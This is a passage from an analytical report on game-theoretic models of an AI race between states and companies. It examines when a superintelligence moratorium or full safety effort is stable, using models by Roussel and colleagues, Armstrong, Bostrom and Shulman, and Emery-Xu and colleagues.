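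Aarne and Petrie use the same inequality to ask who would sign. On their main figures, a leading power with an 80% chance of winning would refuse, because the limit is 74%. It would sign if P(doom) were about 17% or higher, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth 8% more to it. In their analysis the leader is the reluctant party, whereas NIPP expects trouble from the country that is behind.

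The payoffs also depend on the type of chip. Chips that only report what they do should expose a breach quickly, but if the agreement collapsed, each side would have a large stock of computing power ready for a sudden race. Chips that block forbidden uses stop ordinary cheating, but a state that bypassed the block might gain a long lead over rivals whose chips were still restricted.

### Leaders and their citizens

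In all of these models, each country has a single set of payoffs, but the people who decide for it may have quite different ones. Citizens might prefer mutual restraint while their leaders prefer to build alone, because victory would give the leaders power at home as well as abroad. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman describe would then lower G for the public and raise it for those who expect to hold that power.

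Leaders and citizens can value winning differently enough to face different games. Suppose that both countries fear a 20% risk of losing control, and that D = 10 and L = 1. If winning is worth 1 to citizens, their restraint threshold is 9.1% and they are in an assurance game. If it is worth 5 to leaders, their threshold is 33%. Each leader then expects to gain 2 by building alone, although each would lose 0.4 on average in a joint race, so the leaders are in a prisoner's dilemma.

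Katzke and Futerman do not answer this objection directly. They say that cooperation does not require states to take humanity's point of view. That is true but does little to answer the objection, which is about whose self-interest counts as the state's. A better reply is that leaders would suffer in a disaster like everyone else. But this shows only that some level of fear would restrain them, and in the example that level is more than three times as high for leaders as for citizens.

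Their account of who might control a superintelligence contains a better reply, because whoever ran the system could push the political leadership aside. Suppose a leader who wins the race has a 50% chance of staying in charge, which is worth 5, and a 50% chance of losing power, which is worth −1. Winning is then worth 2 on average, and the leader's restraint threshold drops from 33% to 17%. If the chance of staying in charge is only 25%, the threshold drops to 4.8%, below the citizens' threshold.

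The reply is strongest when leaders are unsure of their subordinates. A ruler who firmly controls the army and the AI companies has less to fear from a successful project, and one such ruler is enough to prevent mutual restraint.

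## A 2026 model of a moratorium on superintelligence

Most payoff tables in the dispute over America and China treat the two as equals, although one side in a race is usually ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel, Lode Lauwaert and colleagues, models a game in which one side has a lead and the winner depends partly on luck. It answers critics who say that a moratorium on superintelligence must go against a state's own interest.

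*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the same group, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, explains that the model is meant to show that a purely selfish state would want a pause under some conditions. The model does not predict that states will pause, or that they could now coordinate a pause. The essay bases its argument on the shared harm from losing control of AI, whereas a missile or a warhead mainly harms the adversary.

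### Payoffs, speed and luck

Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, compete to build superintelligence. The frontrunner leads by a capability gap, Δ. Each state chooses once between a moratorium and racing, and the risk of losing control depends only on the winner's choice. A moratorium means full safety (s = 1), so a state that pauses and still wins never loses control of its system. Racing means s = 0.85, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

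If the winner keeps control of its superintelligence, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0, where the loser gets as much as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both get −C, where C is the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence.

Safety costs speed at a rate of one for one, so a state that gives up 0.15 of safety gains 0.15 of capability on its rival. When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

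P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

and the laggard with probability 1 − P. The noise parameter σ (sigma) sets how much luck matters. At σ = 0.1, an advantage of 0.15 gives a state an 82% chance of winning, and at σ = 0.2 the same advantage gives it 68%. A state's expected utility is

EU = Pr(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + Pr(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C],

where s is its own safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket averages a safe victory and a disaster of the state's own making. The second averages a safe defeat and a disaster made by the rival.

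The payoffs come from an older model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams also trade safety for speed. In that model, the fastest team always wins, a disaster is worth 0, and defeat is never worse than disaster. Roussel and colleagues add luck and allow disaster to be worse than any defeat. The second change matters most for a moratorium. If C = 0, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal states both race.

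### The four thresholds

Each state needs a reason to pause when its rival pauses, and a stronger reason when its rival races. These requirements give four conditions on C. In the table, B = (1 − s)/σ is the speed gained by racing, in units of noise.

| Who pauses | Condition |
|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 |
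| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

Each threshold rises with W and with the state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice. A state that would probably lose has more to gain from extra speed. Dividing that gain by 1 − s, the risk of racing, gives how harmful a disaster must be to cancel it. The final −1 appears because a racer that loses control also forfeits a safe victory worth 1.

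Under the essay's formulas, racing loses its appeal once its expected payoff falls below that of pausing. The essay's text gives a stricter condition, that the expected payoff of racing turns negative. With equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing alone stops being the better choice when C reaches 1.59, though its expected payoff stays positive until C reaches 5.67.

Roussel and colleagues name four outcomes. In Preemption, C is too low for restraint and both states race. Trust is the assurance game. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, mutual pausing is the only equilibrium.

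### Equal rivals

The figures from here on are calculations from the paper's formulas and payoffs, with racing at a 15% risk unless the text gives another.

If two equally capable states both pause, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time but loses control in 15% of those victories, which leaves a 69.5% chance of safe victory and a 12.3% chance of disaster. Racing alone therefore raises the chance of safe victory by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of disaster by 12.3 points. It stops being worthwhile when C reaches 1.59, the restraint threshold.

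The racing threshold is much higher. A state that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of winning, and it already faces a 12.3% chance of disaster because the rival will probably win. Joining the race raises its chance of a safe victory by about 24 points, to 42.5%, and its chance of disaster by less than 3 points, to 15%, so joining is worthwhile until C reaches 8.86.

When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in Trust. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will pause too. The required confidence falls to 48% at C = 3 and 20% at C = 5. The essay concedes that problems of trust and verification might prevent a mutual moratorium even when the cost of disaster is high enough. That is a large concession just above the restraint threshold, where the required confidence is highest.

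The basic game measures every payoff relative to mutual restraint, so its D differs from C. With W = 1, mutual pausing is worth 0.5 to each of two equal states, so the winner's gain G is 0.5 and D is C + 0.5. At the restraint threshold of C = 1.59, disaster is 4.2 times as bad as victory is good. In the basic game, a 15% risk requires a ratio of 5.7. The required ratio is lower in this model because a lone racer may still lose.

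| Equal rivals | Restraint threshold (C) | Racing threshold (C) |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.05 | 2.17 | 53.1 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

More noise lowers both thresholds because speed then does less to improve a racer's chance of winning. At σ = 0.2, a lone racer's chance of winning is 68% instead of 82%, yet a victory is as dangerous as before. As σ approaches zero, the restraint threshold rises no higher than 2.33, while the racing threshold grows without limit. In that limit, a lone racer is certain to win, so a second racer adds no danger, and the result matches the basic game with q = p.

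Cutting W from 1 to 0.7 halves the restraint threshold because it shrinks the prize. The ratio of disaster to victory, both measured relative to mutual restraint, is still 4.2. The lower threshold is therefore a weaker argument for making defeat more bearable than it seems.

### A lead for one side

With a lead of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both states pause. Racing would raise that to 97%, but the 15% risk would reduce its chance of a safe victory to 82.5%. So the frontrunner prefers to pause when the laggard pauses, even if C is zero.

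The laggard faces a very different tradeoff, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. After accounting for loss of control, racing adds 20 percentage points to its chance of a safe victory and 5.7 points to the chance of disaster. The laggard will not pause until C reaches 3.56, so mutual pausing requires C to be at least that high.

If the laggard races, the frontrunner can keep to full safety and still win 62% of the time, because its lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing. Joining the race would raise the frontrunner's chance of a safe victory by 12.6 points and the chance of disaster by 9.3 points, which is worthwhile only if C is below 1.35. When C is between 1.35 and 3.56, therefore, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This outcome is called Subversion, a name that may make it sound worse for everyone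 else than it is, since the total chance of disaster is 5.7%, compared with 15% if both race.

| Frontrunner's lead (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Mutual pausing stable from | Mutual racing ends at | Outcome between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C = 1.59 | C = 8.86 | Trust |
| 0.1 | C = 2.79 | C = 4.31 | Trust |
| 0.2 | C = 3.56 | C = 1.35 | Subversion |
| 0.3 | C = 3.93 | Never stable | Subversion |

A lead removes the assurance region because it pulls the two states' thresholds apart. Mutual pausing needs the consent of the laggard, which grows more reluctant as it falls behind. Mutual racing needs the frontrunner, which has less and less reason to take risks. Trust exists only while the laggard's threshold for keeping a mutual pause is below the frontrunner's threshold for leaving a race. From the formulas, that requires

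Δ < (1 − s) + σ ln s,

or a lead of less than 0.134 when σ = 0.1. This is a little less than the speed that racing buys, and it does not depend on W. Once the laggard can no longer catch up by cutting corners, the frontrunner stops having to match it.

More noise helps here too. With the same lead of 0.2 but σ = 0.2, mutual pausing becomes stable at 1.57 instead of 3.56.

If the United States is the frontrunner, greater American fear of losing control cannot make mutual restraint stable, because China is the side with the incentive to break it. NIPP also expects the country that is behind to break a freeze, but it blames the character of the Chinese government, whereas the model gives both states the same preferences. Their preferences may in fact differ, since China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about coming first. One reader of the essay from Chair Ethics and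 AI at KU Leuven raised the same objection. A laggard that cares less about coming first, with W = 0.3, would keep a mutual pause once C reaches 0.37, about a tenth of the level needed when W = 1.

### A pause that still produces a winner

The laggard's reluctance depends heavily on the model's definition of a moratorium. When both states pause, they agree to compete at full safety, and one of them still builds superintelligence and wins. This is much like the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues when both countries keep to the baseline pace. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, by contrast, a mutual pause means that nobody builds superintelligence.

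The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, asks for something closer to abstention. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The model's pause could represent the period after scientists reach that consensus, when states may build superintelligence, but only safely. The model has no counterpart to the prohibition itself or to public buy-in.

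The difference changes the threshold. Suppose that mutual pausing means nobody builds, that a lone builder is sure to finish, and that each state values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory. A state that breaks the pause expects 0.85 − 0.15C, so restraint is stable if C is at least 2.33. If a world without superintelligence were as bad as defeat, C would have to be at least 5.67. If it were worth 0.85 or more, restraint would be stable even at C = 0. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much a state values the present world, which the model leaves out.

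Abstention would also change the frontrunner's attitude. In the model, the frontrunner gladly accepts a mutual pause because it keeps its lead and an 88% chance of victory. Under a real prohibition it would lose both, and at the same valuation of 0.5 it would need C = 2.33, as the laggard does. Aarne and Petrie, who treat an agreement as worth the same to both powers, found that the leader was the reluctant one. The two results do not really conflict, because the pause here preserves the leader's advantage, while theirs suspends it.

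### Noise and the possibility of superintelligence

In the model, the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them builds superintelligence at every value of σ. Raising σ pushes both chances towards 50%, which makes the laggard more likely to win. So σ does not represent uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, as Roussel and colleagues describe it. The model therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a degree of such uncertainty gives states a more self-interested basis for cooperation.

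The literature behind the formula treats the parameter as luck. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) survey the equations that economists use to turn effort into chances of winning, and report that the parameter is interpreted as the noise in the contest. At one extreme the outcome is a lottery, and at the other the greater effort is certain to win. A separate family of equations allows for a contest that nobody wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the same formula with a decisiveness parameter m, which is 1/σ. In their interpretation, a state with little capability may win through luck when m is low.

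Real doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would not change the thresholds in the simplest case. Suppose there is a 40% chance that it is impossible, that this chance doesn't depend on what the states do, and that racing towards an impossible goal costs nothing. Pausing and racing then lead to the same result 40% of the time, so every difference between their expected payoffs shrinks by 40%, and mutual pausing is still stable from C = 1.59. Doubt could favour restraint if a failed race wasted a great deal of money, but the model doesn't include that cost. Its results support the narrower claim that states have less reason to race when extra speed does little to decide the winner.

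### The fixed 15% risk

Neither state can choose how dangerous its racing is. The 15% figure is close to the results of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Answers to three questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment averaged 14% to 19%, though the medians were 5% or 10%. But those questions covered future AI as a whole, while the model requires the extra risk that one state creates by hurrying instead of taking full care. A researcher might put that extra risk well above or well below the overall risk.

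| Risk taken by a racer (equal rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Restraint threshold (C) | Racing threshold (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 21.3 |

In the model, a more dangerous way of racing makes a mutual pause easier to keep but a mutual race harder to leave. The race is harder to leave because states that accept more risk move faster. A rival that accepts a 30% risk is twice as far ahead as one that accepts 15%, and a state that pauses against it has almost no chance of winning.

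The 5% row is a problem for the paper's conclusion. At C = 2, a 15% risk would deter either state from breaking a mutual pause, but a 5% risk would not. The pause looks stable only because the model doesn't let states break it at the lower risk, which a state free to choose its own level of safety would do.

The assumption that careful development is completely safe is equally strong, though the results depend on it less. If careful development carried a 5% risk and racing a 20% risk, with the same difference in speed, the thresholds would be 1.46 and 8.28.

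### Limits the paper acknowledges

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications. They say a third option, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, would be more realistic than a binary choice, though they suspect it would be rational only under quite specific circumstances. They also note that the game happens once, while a real race unfolds over time. In a real race, a state might pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its opponent. The essay adds that nobody has defined precisely where very capable AI ends and superintelligence begins, which is a difficulty for any race model with a finish.

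They think that having more than two competitors would probably make a moratorium harder. They also conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead might make it easier. That would be worth testing, because the known lead strongly affects the model's results.

The authors treat C as an objective quantity that is the same for both states and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. They cite opinion polls and new safety institutions as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but neither measures C, and they write in their essay that current investment suggests the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh its costs. They also acknowledge that treating each nation as one actor is a simplification. An American president, for example, also competes in elections on a four-year cycle, and the short-term choices that help win them may go against the country's long-term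 interest.

The model assumes that the race stops when one state succeeds, and of its limits, this one affects the numbers most. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If it always does, its system can cause the same disaster, and the two systems fail independently, then a joint race between equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 carries a 27.75% chance of disaster instead of 15%. Mutual pausing becomes stable at C = 1.30, and mutual racing stops being stable at C = 1.62 instead of 8.86.

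## Safety effort as a continuous choice

A government or company that decides to build powerful AI still has to decide how carefully to build it. It can test a system for a week or a year, and it can fix a known flaw or release the system anyway. A model with only two options can't represent such decisions, and its results may depend on which two options it includes. Roussel and colleagues defend the binary choice in their moratorium model by arguing that governments actually choose between pausing completely and racing. That is plausible for a ban on building, but less so for an agreement about how much care to take, since each side can fall slightly short of what it promised.

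In the model Armstrong and colleagues published as a report in 2013 and a journal article in 2016, teams can choose any level of safety. Restraint in models of this kind means that both sides choose full safety.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

In the 2013 model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's capability c is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

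A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins. For a complete enemy, with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows both capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety just below s − Δ, which gives the laggard a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay when

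s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which is to say when s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without falling behind, which is its lead Δ divided by the enmity e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, it chooses 0.6 with the same lead.

The laggard has to stay close enough to deter the leader from becoming safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the laggard's safety as (1 − e) times the leader's. In the example with e = 0.5, the laggard therefore chooses 0.3, and the two teams' scores are equal. The leader wins the tie because it is the more capable team, but it would lose if it became any safer.

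Two equal teams have Δ = 0, so they choose no safety and disaster is certain. If both chose some positive s, each would have an even chance of winning. Either could then win for certain by being very slightly less safe, gaining es/2 while adding an arbitrarily small risk. The teams therefore undercut each other's safety, as shops selling identical goods undercut each other's prices, until s = 0. At that point, a team that took more care would lose to a rival whose AI was certain to fail.

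The model's payoffs, which make disaster no worse than losing to a complete enemy, are not the main cause of this bleak result. Equal teams choose zero safety at any positive enmity, even 0.01.

### What the teams know

Teams are unlikely to have exactly equal capabilities when capabilities vary continuously, so Armstrong and colleagues average the risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

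If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, lowering its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain, ε(se/μ), equal to the expected loss, ε/n, gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

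The table below applies the paper's formulas to complete enemies. A larger μ means differences in ability matter more relative to what a team can gain by reducing its safety effort.

| Risk of disaster (e = 1) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
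| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Ignorance is always the safest condition. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an example of an information hazard, where true information does harm. When ability matters a great deal, public knowledge of every team's capability is the most dangerous condition. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. If they know everyone's, the winner can be reckless whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

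When enmity is low, the order can reverse, making private information riskier than public information. For two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both capabilities.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and always does when teams know either nothing or everything. With private knowledge, adding teams can slightly reduce the risk because it makes a weak winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, which is a poor argument for encouraging new entrants.

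### Making disaster worse than any defeat

Let disaster now be worth −C instead of 0, as in the moratorium model, while victory stays at 1 and a safe defeat at 1 − e. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes nobody's choices, and it restores the original scale. Victory is again 1, disaster is again 0, and defeat is worth 1 − e/(1 + C). A cost of disaster is therefore equivalent to dividing enmity by 1 + C, and the leader's safety becomes

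s = (1 + C)Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

This extension is new to this report, but it is little more than a change of units, because Armstrong and colleagues' scale already allowed for disasters worse than any defeat. An enmity of 0.2, for instance, corresponds to a complete enemy who considers disaster four times as bad as victory is good.

In the extension, a leader chooses more safety as the cost C rises. With a lead of 0.1 over a complete enemy, it chooses a safety of 0.1 if C = 0, 0.5 if C = 4 and full safety if C = 9. In general, full safety requires C to be at least e/Δ − 1, which is 99 for a lead of 0.01 over a complete enemy. Exactly equal teams still choose zero safety, however high C is. Fear makes each team value safety more, but it can't outweigh the advantage of cutting safety by an arbitrarily small amount to turn an even chance of winning into a certain win.

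*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes another way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause in which companies promise in advance to give a share τ of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If companies regard the donations as a fraction w as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τw). A pledge of half the profits with w = 0.4 multiplies it by 0.625. If companies valued the donations as highly as their own profits, the same pledge would halve enmity, as a disaster cost of C = 1 does.

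A pledge can go further than fear. If companies promise to donate everything, and prefer the donations to a disaster, enmity falls to zero and even equally matched companies choose full safety. Bova and colleagues also find that companies have the most reason to join when the competition is most dangerous. They acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise, which is a serious weakness because the plan depends on what happens after someone wins.

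### The moratorium payoffs with a free choice of safety

Luck changes the result for evenly matched states, because a slightly faster state is then only slightly more likely to win. This report's derivation below keeps the payoffs and luck of the moratorium model but lets each state choose any level of safety from 0 to 1.

Take two equally capable states that both choose s, and suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε.

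- Its chance of winning rises from one half by ε/(4σ), where σ is the noise in the race.
- Winning instead of losing is worth sW, since the risk of disaster is the same whoever wins. The gain is therefore εsW/(4σ).
- In the half of cases in which it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now higher by ε, and each such disaster costs it 1 + C: the harm itself and the safe victory it forfeits. The expected cost is ε(1 + C)/2.

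The state is content to stay where it is when the gain equals the cost, so the equilibrium safety is

s = 2σ(1 + C)/W, up to a maximum of 1.

With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, safety is 0.2(1 + C), so both states choose full safety only if C is at least 4.

The derivation considers only small changes in safety, so large ones need a separate check. A state's payoff, apart from a part it can't affect, is its chance of winning multiplied by the margin by which winning beats losing. Wherever that margin is positive, the logarithms of both factors are concave in the state's own safety, so their product has a single peak and no large change can do better. For example, at C = 3 the formula gives a safety level of 0.8. A state whose rival chooses 0.8 expects a payoff of −0.200 from matching it, −0.227 from choosing 0.75 and −0.222 from choosing 0.85. As σ approaches zero, the formula's safety level approaches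 zero, the level Armstrong and colleagues found for equal teams.

In the binary game, the restraint threshold was C = 1.59. The threshold differs here because the two games differ in how much a state can cut its safety. The table shows what a state gains or loses by cutting its safety while its rival maintains full safety. Payoffs are scaled so that a safe victory is worth 1.

| Cut in safety | C = 1.59 | C = 3 | C = 4 |
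|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +0.011 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| 0.05 | +0.042 | −0.002 | −0.033 |
| 0.15 | 0 | −0.173 | −0.296 |

At C = 3, a state would lose heavily by racing if its only alternative to full safety were a 15% risk, but it gains a little if it can choose a 1% risk. Small cuts in safety are the most tempting because the chance of winning responds most to speed when the race is even. Each further cut raises the chance of winning by less, and the danger it adds matters more because the state is now more likely to win and bear the result.

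At C = 3, a state gains at most 0.006 from a small cut in safety, but its rival has the same temptation and responds with cuts of its own. Safety stops falling only at 0.8, where disaster has a 20% chance and each state expects −0.2 instead of the 0.5 it would get under mutual full safety. Because the gain from a small cut is so small, a modest penalty would remove the temptation. But inspectors would have to notice a 1% lapse in care, which is surely harder than noticing that a state has resumed a project it promised to halt.

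At C = 1.59, equilibrium safety is only 0.52. At the same C, the binary game has a stable mutual pause, and even a mutual race has at most a 15% risk, because players in that game have no more dangerous option.

Above C = 4, a free choice of safety level has the opposite effect and helps both states reach full safety. In the binary game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium until C reaches 8.86, because a state can leave it only by moving straight to full safety. Suppose that C = 5 and both states run a 15% risk. Moving straight to full safety would lower a state's payoff by 0.106, but raising its safety from 0.85 to 0.87 would increase its payoff by 0.012. Its rival then has a reason to raise its own safety too, and the process continues until both reach full safety, without either having to take a large risk on the other's good faith.

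The restraint and racing thresholds therefore coincide at 4, leaving no range between them where the rivals play an assurance game. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that, at any finite level of luck, the game with known capabilities has exactly one equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Their game has the same form as this one, with W/(1 + C) in place of enmity. Roussel and colleagues attribute the Trust outcome to two departures from the 2013 model, a discrete choice and disasters worse than any defeat. The second amounts to a change of units, so Trust must come from the discrete choice.

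Required trust therefore matters for agreements about whether to build, but much less for agreements about how much care to take. If both sides fear loss of control enough, they will reach full safety by small steps. If they don't, they won't stay at full safety, however confident each is in its rival.

#### Unequal capabilities

When one state is ahead, full safety on both sides again depends on the laggard, whose threshold rises from W/(2σ) − 1 to PW/σ − 1, where P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both are fully safe. With a lead of 0.2, the threshold is 7.8, almost twice that for evenly matched states. For much of the range, however, the lead reduces the danger.

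| Cost of disaster (σ = 0.1, W = 1) | Risk of disaster, equal states | Risk of disaster, lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1.59 | 48% | 36% |
| C = 3 | 20% | 3% |
| C = 4 | 0% | 1.6% |
| C = 7.8 | 0% | 0% |

At C = 3, the frontrunner chooses full safety and the laggard chooses 0.89. Because the laggard wins only 29% of the time, the risk of disaster is about 3%. That may be unacceptable when the disaster could be extinction, but it is much lower than 20%. A higher restraint threshold does not necessarily mean a more dangerous race, because the threshold only marks the point at which both sides take every precaution.

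States may also differ in how much they fear disaster. Suppose two equally capable states have C = 9 and C = 1. Against a rival like itself, the more worried state would choose full safety and the other would choose 0.4. Against each other, they choose 0.78 and 0.70, and the risk of disaster is about 27%. The more worried state chooses less safety than it would against a similar rival, but it leads the other state to choose much more. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar interaction between democracies and autocracies, assuming that democracies mind disasters more. A democracy takes less care against an autocracy than it would against another democracy.

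### Decisiveness

The decisiveness of the race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call m (the inverse of σ), is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In terms of m, the restraint threshold for equal states is

C = mW/2 − 1.

An example with m = 10 and W = 1 shows why. If both states are fully safe, giving up one hundredth of safety raises a state's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.025. It also exposes the state to a 1% risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005(1 + C). The gain and the loss are equal at C = 4. If the race is twice as decisive (m = 20), the same cut raises the chance of winning by 5 points, and C has to reach 9 to offset the gain. If it is half as decisive (m = 5), C = 1.5 is enough. At m = 2, equal states choose full safety even at C = 0.

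The binary model misses most of this effect because its restraint threshold never rises above 2.33. When states can choose smaller breaches, the threshold rises without limit.

Nobody knows the value of m for a race to powerful AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify. They suggest that states believe m is high when they expect research to advance quickly or feel sure of what the research requires. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain. The United States then spent heavily on the bomb, and carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

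The example fits the model, but growing certainty also raised the value of the prize and the fear of Germany, so the example can't show the effect of decisiveness alone. The lesson for AI would be that restraint is harder when rivals are confident of a short, predictable path to victory, whether or not they are right. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress could increase risk in this way.

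They prove that risk, unless it is zero, rises with decisiveness when states know no one's capability or only their own. When all capabilities are known, they prove only that risk is higher in a perfectly decisive race than in one decided by luck. In their simulations, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then declines slightly once m passes about 20.

#### Private and public information

Luck also changes Armstrong and colleagues' findings about information. Knowing no one's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own, but whether that private information is safer than public information depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulation, with μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

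Openness has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart have less reason to race, while states that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. When the race is very decisive, a close rival is a severe threat. As luck matters more, a small cut in safety no longer ensures victory, and close rivals quickly become more careful. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak states that fear they are behind, and their behaviour changes more slowly as the role of luck increases.

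The advantage of secrecy at high decisiveness largely disappears in the limit without luck, where the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both conditions for these same values of μ and enmity. Governments deciding whether to disclose their progress would gain more from knowing m than from a general rule for or against openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
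|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | The missile race of the 1950s, high risk |
| Public information | The space race, high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that build-up, but information about a rival can also speed up a race. Sputnik publicly revealed a close rival and led Eisenhower to give new priority to the delayed American satellite programme.

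These cases illustrate the mechanism but barely test it, because there is only one case for each combination, and the missile and space cases mostly show how fast states built rather than how much safety they gave up.

### More rivals and more ways to fail

Extended to n equal states, the continuous formula gives a restraint threshold of (1 − 1/n)W/σ − 1. With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, the threshold rises from 4 for two states to 7 for five, and it stays below 9 however many states there are. Adding a rival therefore hinders restraint most when there are few to begin with.

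*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of existential catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

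Similarly, two equal states under the moratorium payoffs can both be worse off racing than losing safely. With σ = 0.1 and W = 1, each expects a negative payoff whenever C is between about 0.15 and 3.35, while a certain but safe defeat is worth 0. At C = 2, for example, each chooses a safety of 0.6 and expects −0.5. If one state could prove it had withdrawn for good, the other would have no reason to cut safety, and the state that withdrew would get 0. With many rivals, a single withdrawal does little because the others still compete with each other.

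UChicago Harris also reports that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too. The same is true here, because each state's best safety level rises with its rival's. A promise is useful only if the rival can see whether it is kept, because the state that made it would prefer to break it.

The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the winner's safety a weight γ and the loser's 1 − γ, with γ between one half and 1. Safety falls as the loser's weight grows. If neither state knows its capability and both are complete enemies, equal weights halve equilibrium safety, because a state that cares only about winning gets half the benefit of its own precautions.

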